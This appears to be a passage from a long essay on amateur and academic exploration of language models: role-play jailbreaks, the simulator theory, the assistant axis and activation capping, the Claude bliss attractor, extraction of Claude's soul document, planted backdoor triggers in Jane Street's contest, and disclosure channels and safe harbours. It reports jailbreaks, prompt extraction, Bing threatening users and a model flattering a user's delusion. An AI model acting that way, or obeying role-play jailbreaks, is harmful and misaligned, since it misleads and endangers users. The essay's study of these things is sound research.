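Nobody seems to have run the most telling experiments on Ng's original model. One would move either end of the block by one layer and measure the effect on thousands of new questions. Another would scramble the order of the layers in the second pass, which should ruin the result if the layers carry out distinct steps in sequence, but not if they make a series of similar refinements. A third would use a tool such as the logit lens to find an intermediate result that the block computes, then check whether the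 second pass corrects it.

Even if repeating layers helps, running a larger model might be a better use of the computation. Sukthanker and Cameron found that the unmodified Qwen3-14B ran faster than their best version of the 8B model with repeated layers, and beat it on two of three tests. They also built repetition into three sizes of Qwen3.5 during fine-tuning, and compared each with an identical model trained the same way without repetition. The smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, scored 48.3% with repetition and 44.2% without. Repetition did not improve the models with 4 and 9 billion weights.

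### Removing layers, and training a model to repeat them

Gromov and colleagues had already shown, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (ICLR 2025), that removing many of a model's deeper layers reduces accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues argue that layers that are safe to remove are also safe to repeat, because they are redundant. But repeating them isn't necessarily useful. In Qwen3-8B, the layers that could be removed without much loss were near the end, while the most useful ones to repeat were in the middle. Panuganti likewise found that the measures researchers use to choose layers for removal don't identify good layers to repeat.

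Repetition works more reliably when a model has been trained with it. Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion weights from scratch, on 800 billion tokens, to run a block of layers repeatedly, an approach called recurrent depth. Extra repetitions improved its answers, up to about the number used in training. This approach removes the mismatch in Ng's method because every layer learns to handle vectors that have been through the block several times.

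Developers can also convert an existing model into one that repeats layers. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes a version of Llama with four opening layers, a repeatable block of six layers, and four closing layers. Such conversions take about 50 billion tokens of training, according to Sukthanker and Cameron. A model's original training may also affect how well repetition works. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had gained layers during training.

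In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth. There is no sign that the company got the idea from Ng. Academics had published transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly by 2019, five years before his leaderboard entry.

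## Role-play, jailbreaks and the idea that a chatbot plays a character

Unlike Ng, who had a model's weights and could rearrange its layers, the people who tried ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022 could only type to it. Some of them soon found that the chatbot could follow different rules when they asked it to play another character. AI Dungeon players had used characters to get better arithmetic, but these users used them to get answers that ChatGPT normally refused to give. Prompts that get around a model's safety training in this or other ways are called jailbreaks.

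Such jailbreaks supported the idea that the polite assistant is only one of many characters the same model can produce. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested parts of this idea by examining activations.

### Who the early jailbreakers were

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately tried to get abnormal outputs from language models. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active people in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. The participants included professors, students, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had only finished high school. Some worked for companies such as Microsoft and Google, and a few tested models professionally, but most did it in their own time.

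Most participants said they did it out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what the models might do, and one wanted to show that OpenAI didn't have its models under control. Others hoped for attention on social media or a job. They had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses, while others called it alchemy or spellcasting. One participant thought talking about magic helped people stay honest, because it reminded them that they didn't understand the models.

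The same participant guessed that the scene was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who built on one another's ideas like improvising actors. Professionals learned from them too. One said that their team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and did what Twitter users were doing.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but this partly reflects whom they interviewed. They studied people who shared their results openly, and acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also chose not to count how many people held each view, so the study is better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each was.

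Most participants kept no systematic records. A screenshot of a jailbreak shows that it worked at least once, but not how often, and companies kept changing their models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, later measured the effect of role-play on three open models. They used 1,100 prompts from an academic dataset, each of which cast the model as a character likely to go along with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the request alone. That difference is far too large to be chance, although these weren't the chatbots of 2022.

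### A simulator and its characters

The best-known theory of why this happens is slightly older than ChatGPT. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong. Janus was then a professional at Conjecture, an AI safety company, but like the jailbreakers judged a model by its output, and had spent many hours generating long texts with GPT-3. Scott Alexander then brought the essay to a wider readership on his popular blog, Astral Codex Ten. As he explained, earlier writers had imagined AIs as agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions, but janus argued that GPT was none of these.

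Janus instead compared a text growing token by token to a physical system developing under the laws of physics. In this comparison, the model corresponds to the laws, and the characters in the text are things the laws govern. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

Janus argued that a wrong answer from GPT is a fact about one character in one text, just as a failed exam is a fact about the student and not about the laws of physics, and that a different prompt may produce a character who knows the answer. A good predictor can also write the words of someone who wants power, and of someone who opposes that person, without sharing either one's goals.

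Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, gave the idea an academic form and cited janus. McDonell and Reynolds had also written the first academic description of the AI Dungeon players' trick. The three recommended describing a chatbot as role-playing a character, so that people could use words like "believes" without implying that the model has a mind. They added that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. It keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far. One way to write this is

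probability of the next words = sum over characters of (probability of the character, given the text) × (probability that this character writes those words)

Suppose the text so far is 99% likely to come from a helpful assistant and 1% likely to come from a hostile one. The hostile character would make a certain threat half the time, and the helpful one once in a thousand times. If the chatbot happens to make the threat, the probability of the hostile character rises from 1% to 83% (0.005 divided by 0.00599), so the next reply will probably be hostile too. This could help explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023 and told one that it loved him. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to familiar stories in the training text, such as those about a rejected lover or an AI that turns on people.

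They also suggest a test in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, plays twenty questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers. An object fixed at the start should be the same each time, because the text before the reply hasn't changed. They don't report how often the object changes, and they note that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its choice in hidden notes. Today's reasoning models can do that, so the test fits the chatbots of 2023 better.

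### Objections to the theory

Some readers of janus's essay found it obvious and others thought it was wrong, mostly because they understood "simulate" differently. On a weak reading, generating text is like running a simulation in which the text is the state of the world. On a strong reading, the model makes its predictions by simulating the people who wrote the text. Only the strong reading implies much about the model's internals, and janus's arguments, which rely on GPT's output and training objective, don't establish it. Janus later replied that people who found the essay controversial had mostly misunderstood it.

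Another objection is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them has to factor the number. Training can therefore push a model towards abilities that no writer of its training text had. Janus also believed that a predictor could surpass the people it learned from, so the objection mainly counts against picturing the model as a collection of human characters.

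Janus's evidence for that belief was weaker. The essay cited Decision Transformer, a model that had supposedly reached top results after training on random behaviour. A reader who had run such experiments reported that the model performed only 4% as well with random data as with expert data.

The most important objection to applying this idea to chatbots is that janus was writing about base models, which haven't yet been turned into chatbots by post-training. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far their account applies after post-training, and that the distinction between simulator and character "may start to break down". One character might become something more like the model's own personality.

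Behaviour alone can't easily settle whether a chatbot plays a character, because any reply is one that some character would write. Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. Answering that question requires access to the model's activations.

### How to compute a direction for a trait

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and three others introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It generates replies that show the trait and replies that don't, then subtracts their average activations:

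persona vector v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

This is how Tom White made a smile vector for faces, and it can pick up unrelated differences in the same way, such as the length of the replies. To test whether the vector affects behaviour, researchers add it to the residual stream while the model is writing:

h ← h + α · v

In steering, a positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations point along v, without changing them. According to Lu and colleagues, the 2025 team showed that persona vectors can detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning, and proposed steering during training to prevent unwanted changes. The textbook also describes later work that added together vectors for the Big Five personality traits.

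### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues, who did their research in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They told versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions, such as what it thought of people who take credit for others' work. Repeating the questions with five versions of the role's instructions gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers used another model to remove replies that were out of character, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

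The researchers then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered as themselves, their average activations fell near the consultant end, 0.03 away from it on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers all the roles. On the next nine directions, the averages were much nearer the middle.

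This led the team to define

assistant axis = average activations as the default assistant − average of all the role vectors

They tested the axis by adding it back into the models' activations. Normally, a model told to be a debugger accepts the job but still says that it is a language model. When pushed away from the assistant, Qwen claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Pushing the models towards the assistant made jailbreaks succeed much less often. In those cases, the models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

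The experiment on base models is the most relevant to janus's theory. The team took the axis from the chatbot versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the base versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Pushing the base models towards the assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already corresponded to something in the models before they were trained as assistants. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly builds on helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

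### Drift during a conversation

The models also moved along the axis when nobody attempted a jailbreak. The researchers had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one example, a simulated user believed they were uncovering a new kind of mind, and Qwen told them they were "touching the edges of something real".

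A model's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. In one conversation that began with a jailbreak, a series of ordinary practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time. This counts against a strict version of the calculation above, in which one hostile reply commits the model to a hostile character.

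Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance isn't always harmful. Models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

To stop the drift, the team set a minimum for the activations along the axis, a method they call activation capping:

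h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2 to a reply that measures 3 along the axis and leaves one that measures 8 unchanged. Applying the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the minimum, so the result probably looks slightly better than it would on new prompts.

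### Which part of the idea holds up

These experiments support what the jailbreakers had noticed in practice. The assistant is one of many characters these models can produce, a prompt can move a model away from it, and pushing the model back makes it safer. The base-model results also support the claim by janus and Shanahan's group that the characters come from the training text. Lu and colleagues cite Shanahan and colleagues, who cite janus's essay.

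The axis might partly measure whether the model is following an instruction to play a role. All the role vectors came from replies to such instructions, while the default replies were given without them. But the drift happened without any such instruction, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The experiments don't show that a chatbot is separate from all its characters. If post-training had given the model a personality of its own, which prompts could temporarily suppress, researchers would probably find a similar axis. The default assistant's position at the far end suggests that post-training does make it special, which janus's theory covers least. The main directions among the roles also explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The team tested medium-sized open models without reasoning training, so the results may not apply to the leading chatbots.

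### Infinite Backrooms

In 2024 the artist and designer Andy Ayrey left copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talking to each other, and published the conversations as Infinite Backrooms. The project became famous that autumn through Truth Terminal, a related AI account on X to which the investor Marc Andreessen had earlier sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The news site Daily Dot quotes a viral post claiming that two AIs had created a meme and that another had spread it, leading to a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Ayrey had chosen the model and set up the conversations, so the AIs were less independent than the post suggested.

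The Backrooms made it easy to see that two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, could have very strange conversations. But an archive of strange conversations can't show how often this happens or how much it depends on the opening instructions. Finding out requires running many conversations from known prompts and counting the results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025), a report on testing of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4 that began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies soon discussed consciousness, then thanked each other, and finally moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emojis and near-empty messages representing silence. The company called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into.

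| Set-up | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two copies, open-ended | 90–100% soon discussed consciousness or their own existence; most reached spiritual themes by turn 30 |
| Two copies, free to stop at any time | They stopped after about 7 turns, typically before the spiritual phase |
| Automated safety tests with set tasks or roles | About 13% reached the spiritual state within 50 turns |

A forum post, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, gives the rate of spiritual bliss in open-ended conversations as about 100%. That figure fits how often the conversations turned to consciousness, but Anthropic reports only that "most" became spiritual. Some of the company's averages can also mislead. The spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, or about 3,000 times in 200 conversations, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation.

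Outsiders had noticed the drift first. The original report said that Anthropic had seen it in other Claude models. In July 2025 the company added a footnote linking to three posts on X, two by janus (under the account name repligate) and one by anthrupad. Based on the ID numbers in the links, the posts date from March, November and December 2024, between five and fourteen months before the report.

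### What the transcripts can show

The measurements are good evidence that Claude Opus 4 tended strongly to drift this way under these conditions. Anthropic says it hadn't trained the model to do so. But an opening like "You have complete freedom" is still a prompt, and in the published examples the first message already asks the other AI about its experiences.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to what happens when an image generator repeatedly copies its own pictures. The blog credits that discovery to Gene Kogan, the artist who had tried out DeepDream's layers. A slight bias, too small to notice in one copy, builds up over many. Suppose each reply keeps 95% of the spiritual content of the last one and adds 0.1 of its own:

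level after n replies = 2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The level rises towards 2, 20 times the amount in the first reply. It gets 30% of the way there after 7 replies and 79% after 30, so conversations that end early would seldom look spiritual. A human user who keeps changing the subject would hold the level down. For example, if each reply kept only half of the previous content, the level would never exceed 0.2. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Anthropic's conversations that ended early and Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most. When two copies talk, that message always comes from another Claude with the same bias.

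This doesn't explain why the bias is spiritual. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) examined two long conversations about AI consciousness and the fate of the cosmos, and traced likely ancient and modern sources for their images and myths. The training text therefore contains plenty of such material, but also plenty on other subjects.

The transcripts also can't show that Claude felt bliss, because a model that had learned how people write about mystical experience could produce the same words without feeling anything. Anthropic writes that any connection between such expressions and real experience is unclear. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) is more critical, arguing that developers benefit when people think a model "understands". Anthropic also showed Claude the transcripts, and Claude described them as positive,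 joyous states, but this adds little evidence because the description is more text from the same model.

The bliss may be related to the mystical prose that Llama and Gemma wrote when researchers pushed them away from the assistant. Two copies of Claude might gradually stop playing the assistant because neither gives the other a task. Or an assistant trained to be warm, curious and appreciative might become an exaggerated version of itself when it talks to another one. Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude, but Anthropic could measure both copies along the axis during such a conversation. Steady movement away from the assistant end would support the first explanation, while staying near it would support the second.

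## How laboratories have dealt with outside explorers

Anthropic credited janus and anthrupad in a footnote, a more direct response than most of the outsiders in these cases got. Companies have given people code and weights, but they have also fixed oddities without comment and withdrawn models that people were still studying. Some now run bounties and access programmes, usually with limits on what participants may test or publish.

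### Releasing code and weights

Google gave up little when it released the DeepDream notebook in July 2015, since outsiders had already built a similar program from published research. In return, many people tried the program on other layers and networks. One of them, Øygard, used a blurring technique that Google's engineers later credited.

OpenAI was more selective in January 2021, when it released CLIP's weights but not DALL-E's. Artists soon made pictures with CLIP anyway, so withholding DALL-E didn't keep text-to-image tools from the public for long. But it made research harder, since Crowson's team couldn't compare its method with OpenAI's full models.

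A company may also release a model to hold back its competitors. In an October 2022 email made public in a lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers (Willison, 2026). He told the board that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. OpenAI released GPT-oss in August 2025. Whatever the company's reasons, the release let Finke investigate the training data behind GPT-5.

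### Repairing and retiring models

Rumbelow and Watkins published their first post on glitch tokens on 5 February 2023. Nine days later they added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although GPT-3 still gave strange replies on the company's site for developers. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the change. The company may have switched to a new token vocabulary, since the ChatGPT model it released to developers on 1 March had no single token for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

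A new vocabulary would have removed the known glitch tokens but not their cause. GreaterWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, a list of 20 posts, includes one from April 2023 about anomalous tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The repair helped ChatGPT's users but prevented anyone from repeating the experiments on the repaired version. One reader of the original post had suggested keeping such findings private until OpenAI claimed its models were reliable, so that the company couldn't fix the faults first. That would preserve the evidence but leave users with a known fault, which is hard to justify if the fault can hurt anyone.

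Retiring a model removes far more evidence than patching it. In its July 2023 notice *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI gave developers six months to stop using its GPT-3 models, including one that Watkins had studied. By then 97% of developers' use of its GPT models went through a newer chat interface, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to retire the older models. After the deadline, programs set to use the base model "davinci" would automatically get a replacement, "davinci-002". Someone rerunning an old experiment could therefore get results from a different model without seeing an error message.

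Watkins later turned to GPT-2 and GPT-J, which no company can withdraw because their weights are public. In December 2024 he posted about the tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan" in both models. But these models were trained separately from GPT-3, so their outputs can't show what GPT-3 would have written.

Academics have also faced losing access to models they study. According to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, OpenAI gave three days' notice in March 2023 that it would end access to Codex, its model for writing code. A search found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access "for a limited period of time", without saying how long.

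The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that Codex had always been a free, limited test version. The company kept it running for a while after its planned end. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) describes a 15-minute failure of a Codex model on 2 June, more than two months after that date.

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus, which Andy Ayrey used for Infinite Backrooms, on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat site and to developers who ask. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company acknowledges that retiring models limits research. It does not promise to keep other models available, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

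The Decoder reports that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later study possible, but outsiders can't experiment on weights in storage. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the AI might copy itself elsewhere. A reader suggested keeping such weights offline in a secure building where safety researchers could examine them. That would answer much of the objection, although it wouldn't give hobbyists access.

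### The document inside Claude Opus 4.5

In late November 2025, Richard Weiss, a frequent user of language models, was looking for the system prompt of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5. A system prompt is text that a company puts before every conversation. Some of Claude's replies included an extra section called "soul_overview". Weiss then recovered about 14,000 tokens of text describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

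Models often invent parts of their system prompts, so Weiss considered that explanation first. But when he regenerated the reply ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark, according to Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. A model that is making up text usually has several plausible choices for the next token. Suppose it makes the same choice 99% of the time. The chance of repeating a 1,000-token passage exactly is then

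0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. This assumes that the model chooses its tokens with some randomness, since at temperature 0 it would probably repeat an invention just as faithfully. However, other users also obtained matching passages, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, so the text was probably not a product of one particular conversation.

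Repetition is good evidence that Claude had memorised the text, but it can't show who wrote the text or why Claude had learned it, since a model can also memorise a web page that appears many times in its training data. On 2 December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples of the desired output. She said the recovered versions weren't always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Willison had seen Weiss's find earlier but waited for confirmation before reporting it.

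The document calls Anthropic's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet" that companies focused on safety should be at the forefront. It attributes most foreseeable failures of AI models to bad values, limited knowledge or a lack of skill in turning good values and knowledge into good actions. It also tells Claude to be wary of instructions hidden in the material it processes. Willison suggests that this passage could help explain why Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection better than other models. The obvious test is to train the same model without the passage, which only Anthropic can do.

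On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* and gave up nearly all copyright in it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the document at over 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times the length of Weiss's text. A passage that appears in only one of the two may therefore reflect a later revision rather than an error in the recovery. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly to generate training data and to rank Claude's responses during training.

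Weiss probably had more effect on when the public learned about the document than on whether it did. Askell wrote in December that Anthropic already intended to release it, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) notes that the company had published an earlier constitution in May 2023. The new document's lead authors are Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and the other contributors include Chris Olah, who had worked on DeepDream as an intern. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers in its acknowledgements but doesn't name Weiss.

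Both texts are evidence of what Anthropic wanted Claude to be like, but being able to recite a description of good character doesn't show that a model has it.

### Bounties and reporting channels

Weiss published his find on a forum. A company's formal channels would have been a poor fit, since most of them are for security problems. OpenAI, for example, rewards people who report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws in its systems. It wouldn't normally reward a report about an invented word that produces monsters or a chatbot that can't find a seahorse emoji.

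Jailbreaks are closer to what these programmes cover, but many companies exclude them too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) reviews the options for disclosing them. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, the programme in which Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers. Both therefore have experience of the existing channels and an interest in better ones.

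| Channel | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | People the company accepts | Non-disclosure agreement; Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has fixed |
| Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | Anyone | No payment and no such agreement; participants may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other companies |
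| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No suitable way to explain the method and no promise of action |
| The safety email address of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Anyone | No guaranteed reply |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the SpaceXAI address to report a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated response. We can't tell from one report how the company usually treats them. Google has said that formal programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

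They attribute the unusually open terms of the Fable 5 programme to outside pressure. The US government had cut off access to the model within days of its launch, reportedly because it could help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle such reports. This is plausible, but the company may also think that details of weapons jailbreaks are more dangerous to publish. That could justify secrecy before a jailbreak is fixed, but it is a weaker reason to forbid even a general description afterwards.

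The agreements also remove one of the main rewards for outsiders. Several jailbreakers interviewed by Inie and colleagues hoped for attention or a job, but people can't build a reputation on findings they aren't allowed to mention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead.

Researcher access programmes have a different weakness: the company chooses who gets in. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that companies often didn't notify the applicants they rejected, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. These reports came from informal conversations among people already doing such work, so they don't show how common the problem was, and they leave out anyone who had given up.

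### Artists testing Sora

OpenAI also invited artists to try products before release. In November 2024, a group with early access to its video generator, Sora, put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora. OpenAI suspended early access about three hours later. In an open letter, the group objected that hundreds of artists were testing the product and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI replied that nobody had to take part or give feedback.

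The artists had a better claim to payment than someone who explores a public chatbot out of curiosity, because OpenAI recruited them and controlled what they could show. The company's reply answers the charge that it forced anyone to work, but not the complaint that it benefited from unpaid testing.

### Public tools and planted triggers

Interpretability tools let outsiders study a model's internals as well as report its odd behaviour. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, lets anyone look up features in open models, see which texts activate them and change a feature's strength while a model writes. In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracing software that participants in its fellowship programme had developed with Neuronpedia's team. It graphs the features active on a given prompt and estimates how much each one contributed to the others and to the next token. The user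 can then change a feature and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

An amateur can therefore run the kind of experiment that would have made Vogel's explanation of the seahorse loops more convincing. However, the software needs a model's weights, so outsiders can use it on small open models such as Google's Gemma 2 but not on Claude. They still have to assume that Claude works in similar ways to the open models.

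In early 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the hidden trigger prompts it had trained into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants got the full weights, a smaller warm-up model and online access to the large models' replies and activations.

Kruger (2026) reported solving all three models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, saladino93 made no progress with prompts and activations but solved some of the models by examining their weights. This suggests that access to the weights mattered, although it is one person's experience.

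Jane Street later gave some of the answers, which tushard summarises in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first 15 digits of pi made the warm-up model reply with the golden ratio. Merely mentioning pi often worked too, which the firm had not intended. One large model, when given a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules, worked out the next board.

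Entrants also found behaviour that the firm had not planted, including replies in German and outputs that resembled jailbreaks. The organisers could identify which oddities they had planted, while people who explored Loab or " petertodd" had no comparable record to check their findings against.

The contest may also help Jane Street recruit. After an earlier puzzle, in which entrants had to work out what a small neural network did, the firm wrote that anyone who could solve it had a decent chance of fitting in there. The firm had designed that network so that a search like DeepDream's would fail.

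### Protection for good-faith research

Someone who tests whether a chatbot will produce harmful text may break its terms of service, a risk Kelly did not obviously run by typing "Crungus". In early 2024 the terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Companies could close an account without explanation, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

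"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The case it describes is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen and Gary Marcus had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, and replacing accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

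Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises, which they call legal and technical safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company wouldn't sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and waive claims under the law against bypassing copyright protections. Researchers had some reason to fear lawsuits. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Under the technical promise, a company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any it had wrongly suspended.

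Malicious users could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, and that someone outside the company should be able to review the decision. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. Judging people by their conduct works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine that conduct afterwards. It is harder for suspensions, because a company has to decide while an unknown user is still sending suspicious prompts.

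One of their proposals is for universities and non-profits to vouch for researchers in advance. That would help many academics but probably not people like KaryoKleptid or kaiokendev, who worked under pseudonyms. Their other proposal, an independent appeal after a suspension, would suit them better.

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research. But in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that such protections might not cover jailbreaks. Nobody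 seems to have measured whether these protections have led more people to test models.

### Reporting a flaw once

The same flaw often affects several companies' models. Other developers reused GPT-2's vocabulary, for instance, and their models had glitch tokens as a result, so a private report to OpenAI would not have reached everyone who needed it. Rumbelow and Watkins reached them all by publishing their findings, which was reasonable because a garbled username is fairly harmless. Publishing a jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon would be much more dangerous.

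In 2025 Shayne Longpre and others proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a centre to pass reports to every affected developer and track the repairs. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the existing options as emailing a developer and perhaps hearing nothing, or shaming the company on social media.

The group has since built a system called FLARE-AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions relevant to each case. It accepts flaws of any kind, so it could take a report of a glitch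 token as well as a jailbreak.

When FLARE-AI was released on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body that would also grade reports, credit and pay the people who sent them, and publish how long companies took to fix each problem. Developers would have to fund the payments and agree to take part.

### Objections to wider access

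A reporting channel open to everyone can attract more bad reports than its staff can check. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 to stop rewarding poorly researched reports, many of them written by AI. Channels for reporting on language models may be even more vulnerable to this problem, because a single strange reply is easy to produce and hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues' form helps by collecting the details staff need, but someone still has to repeat the test and count the results.

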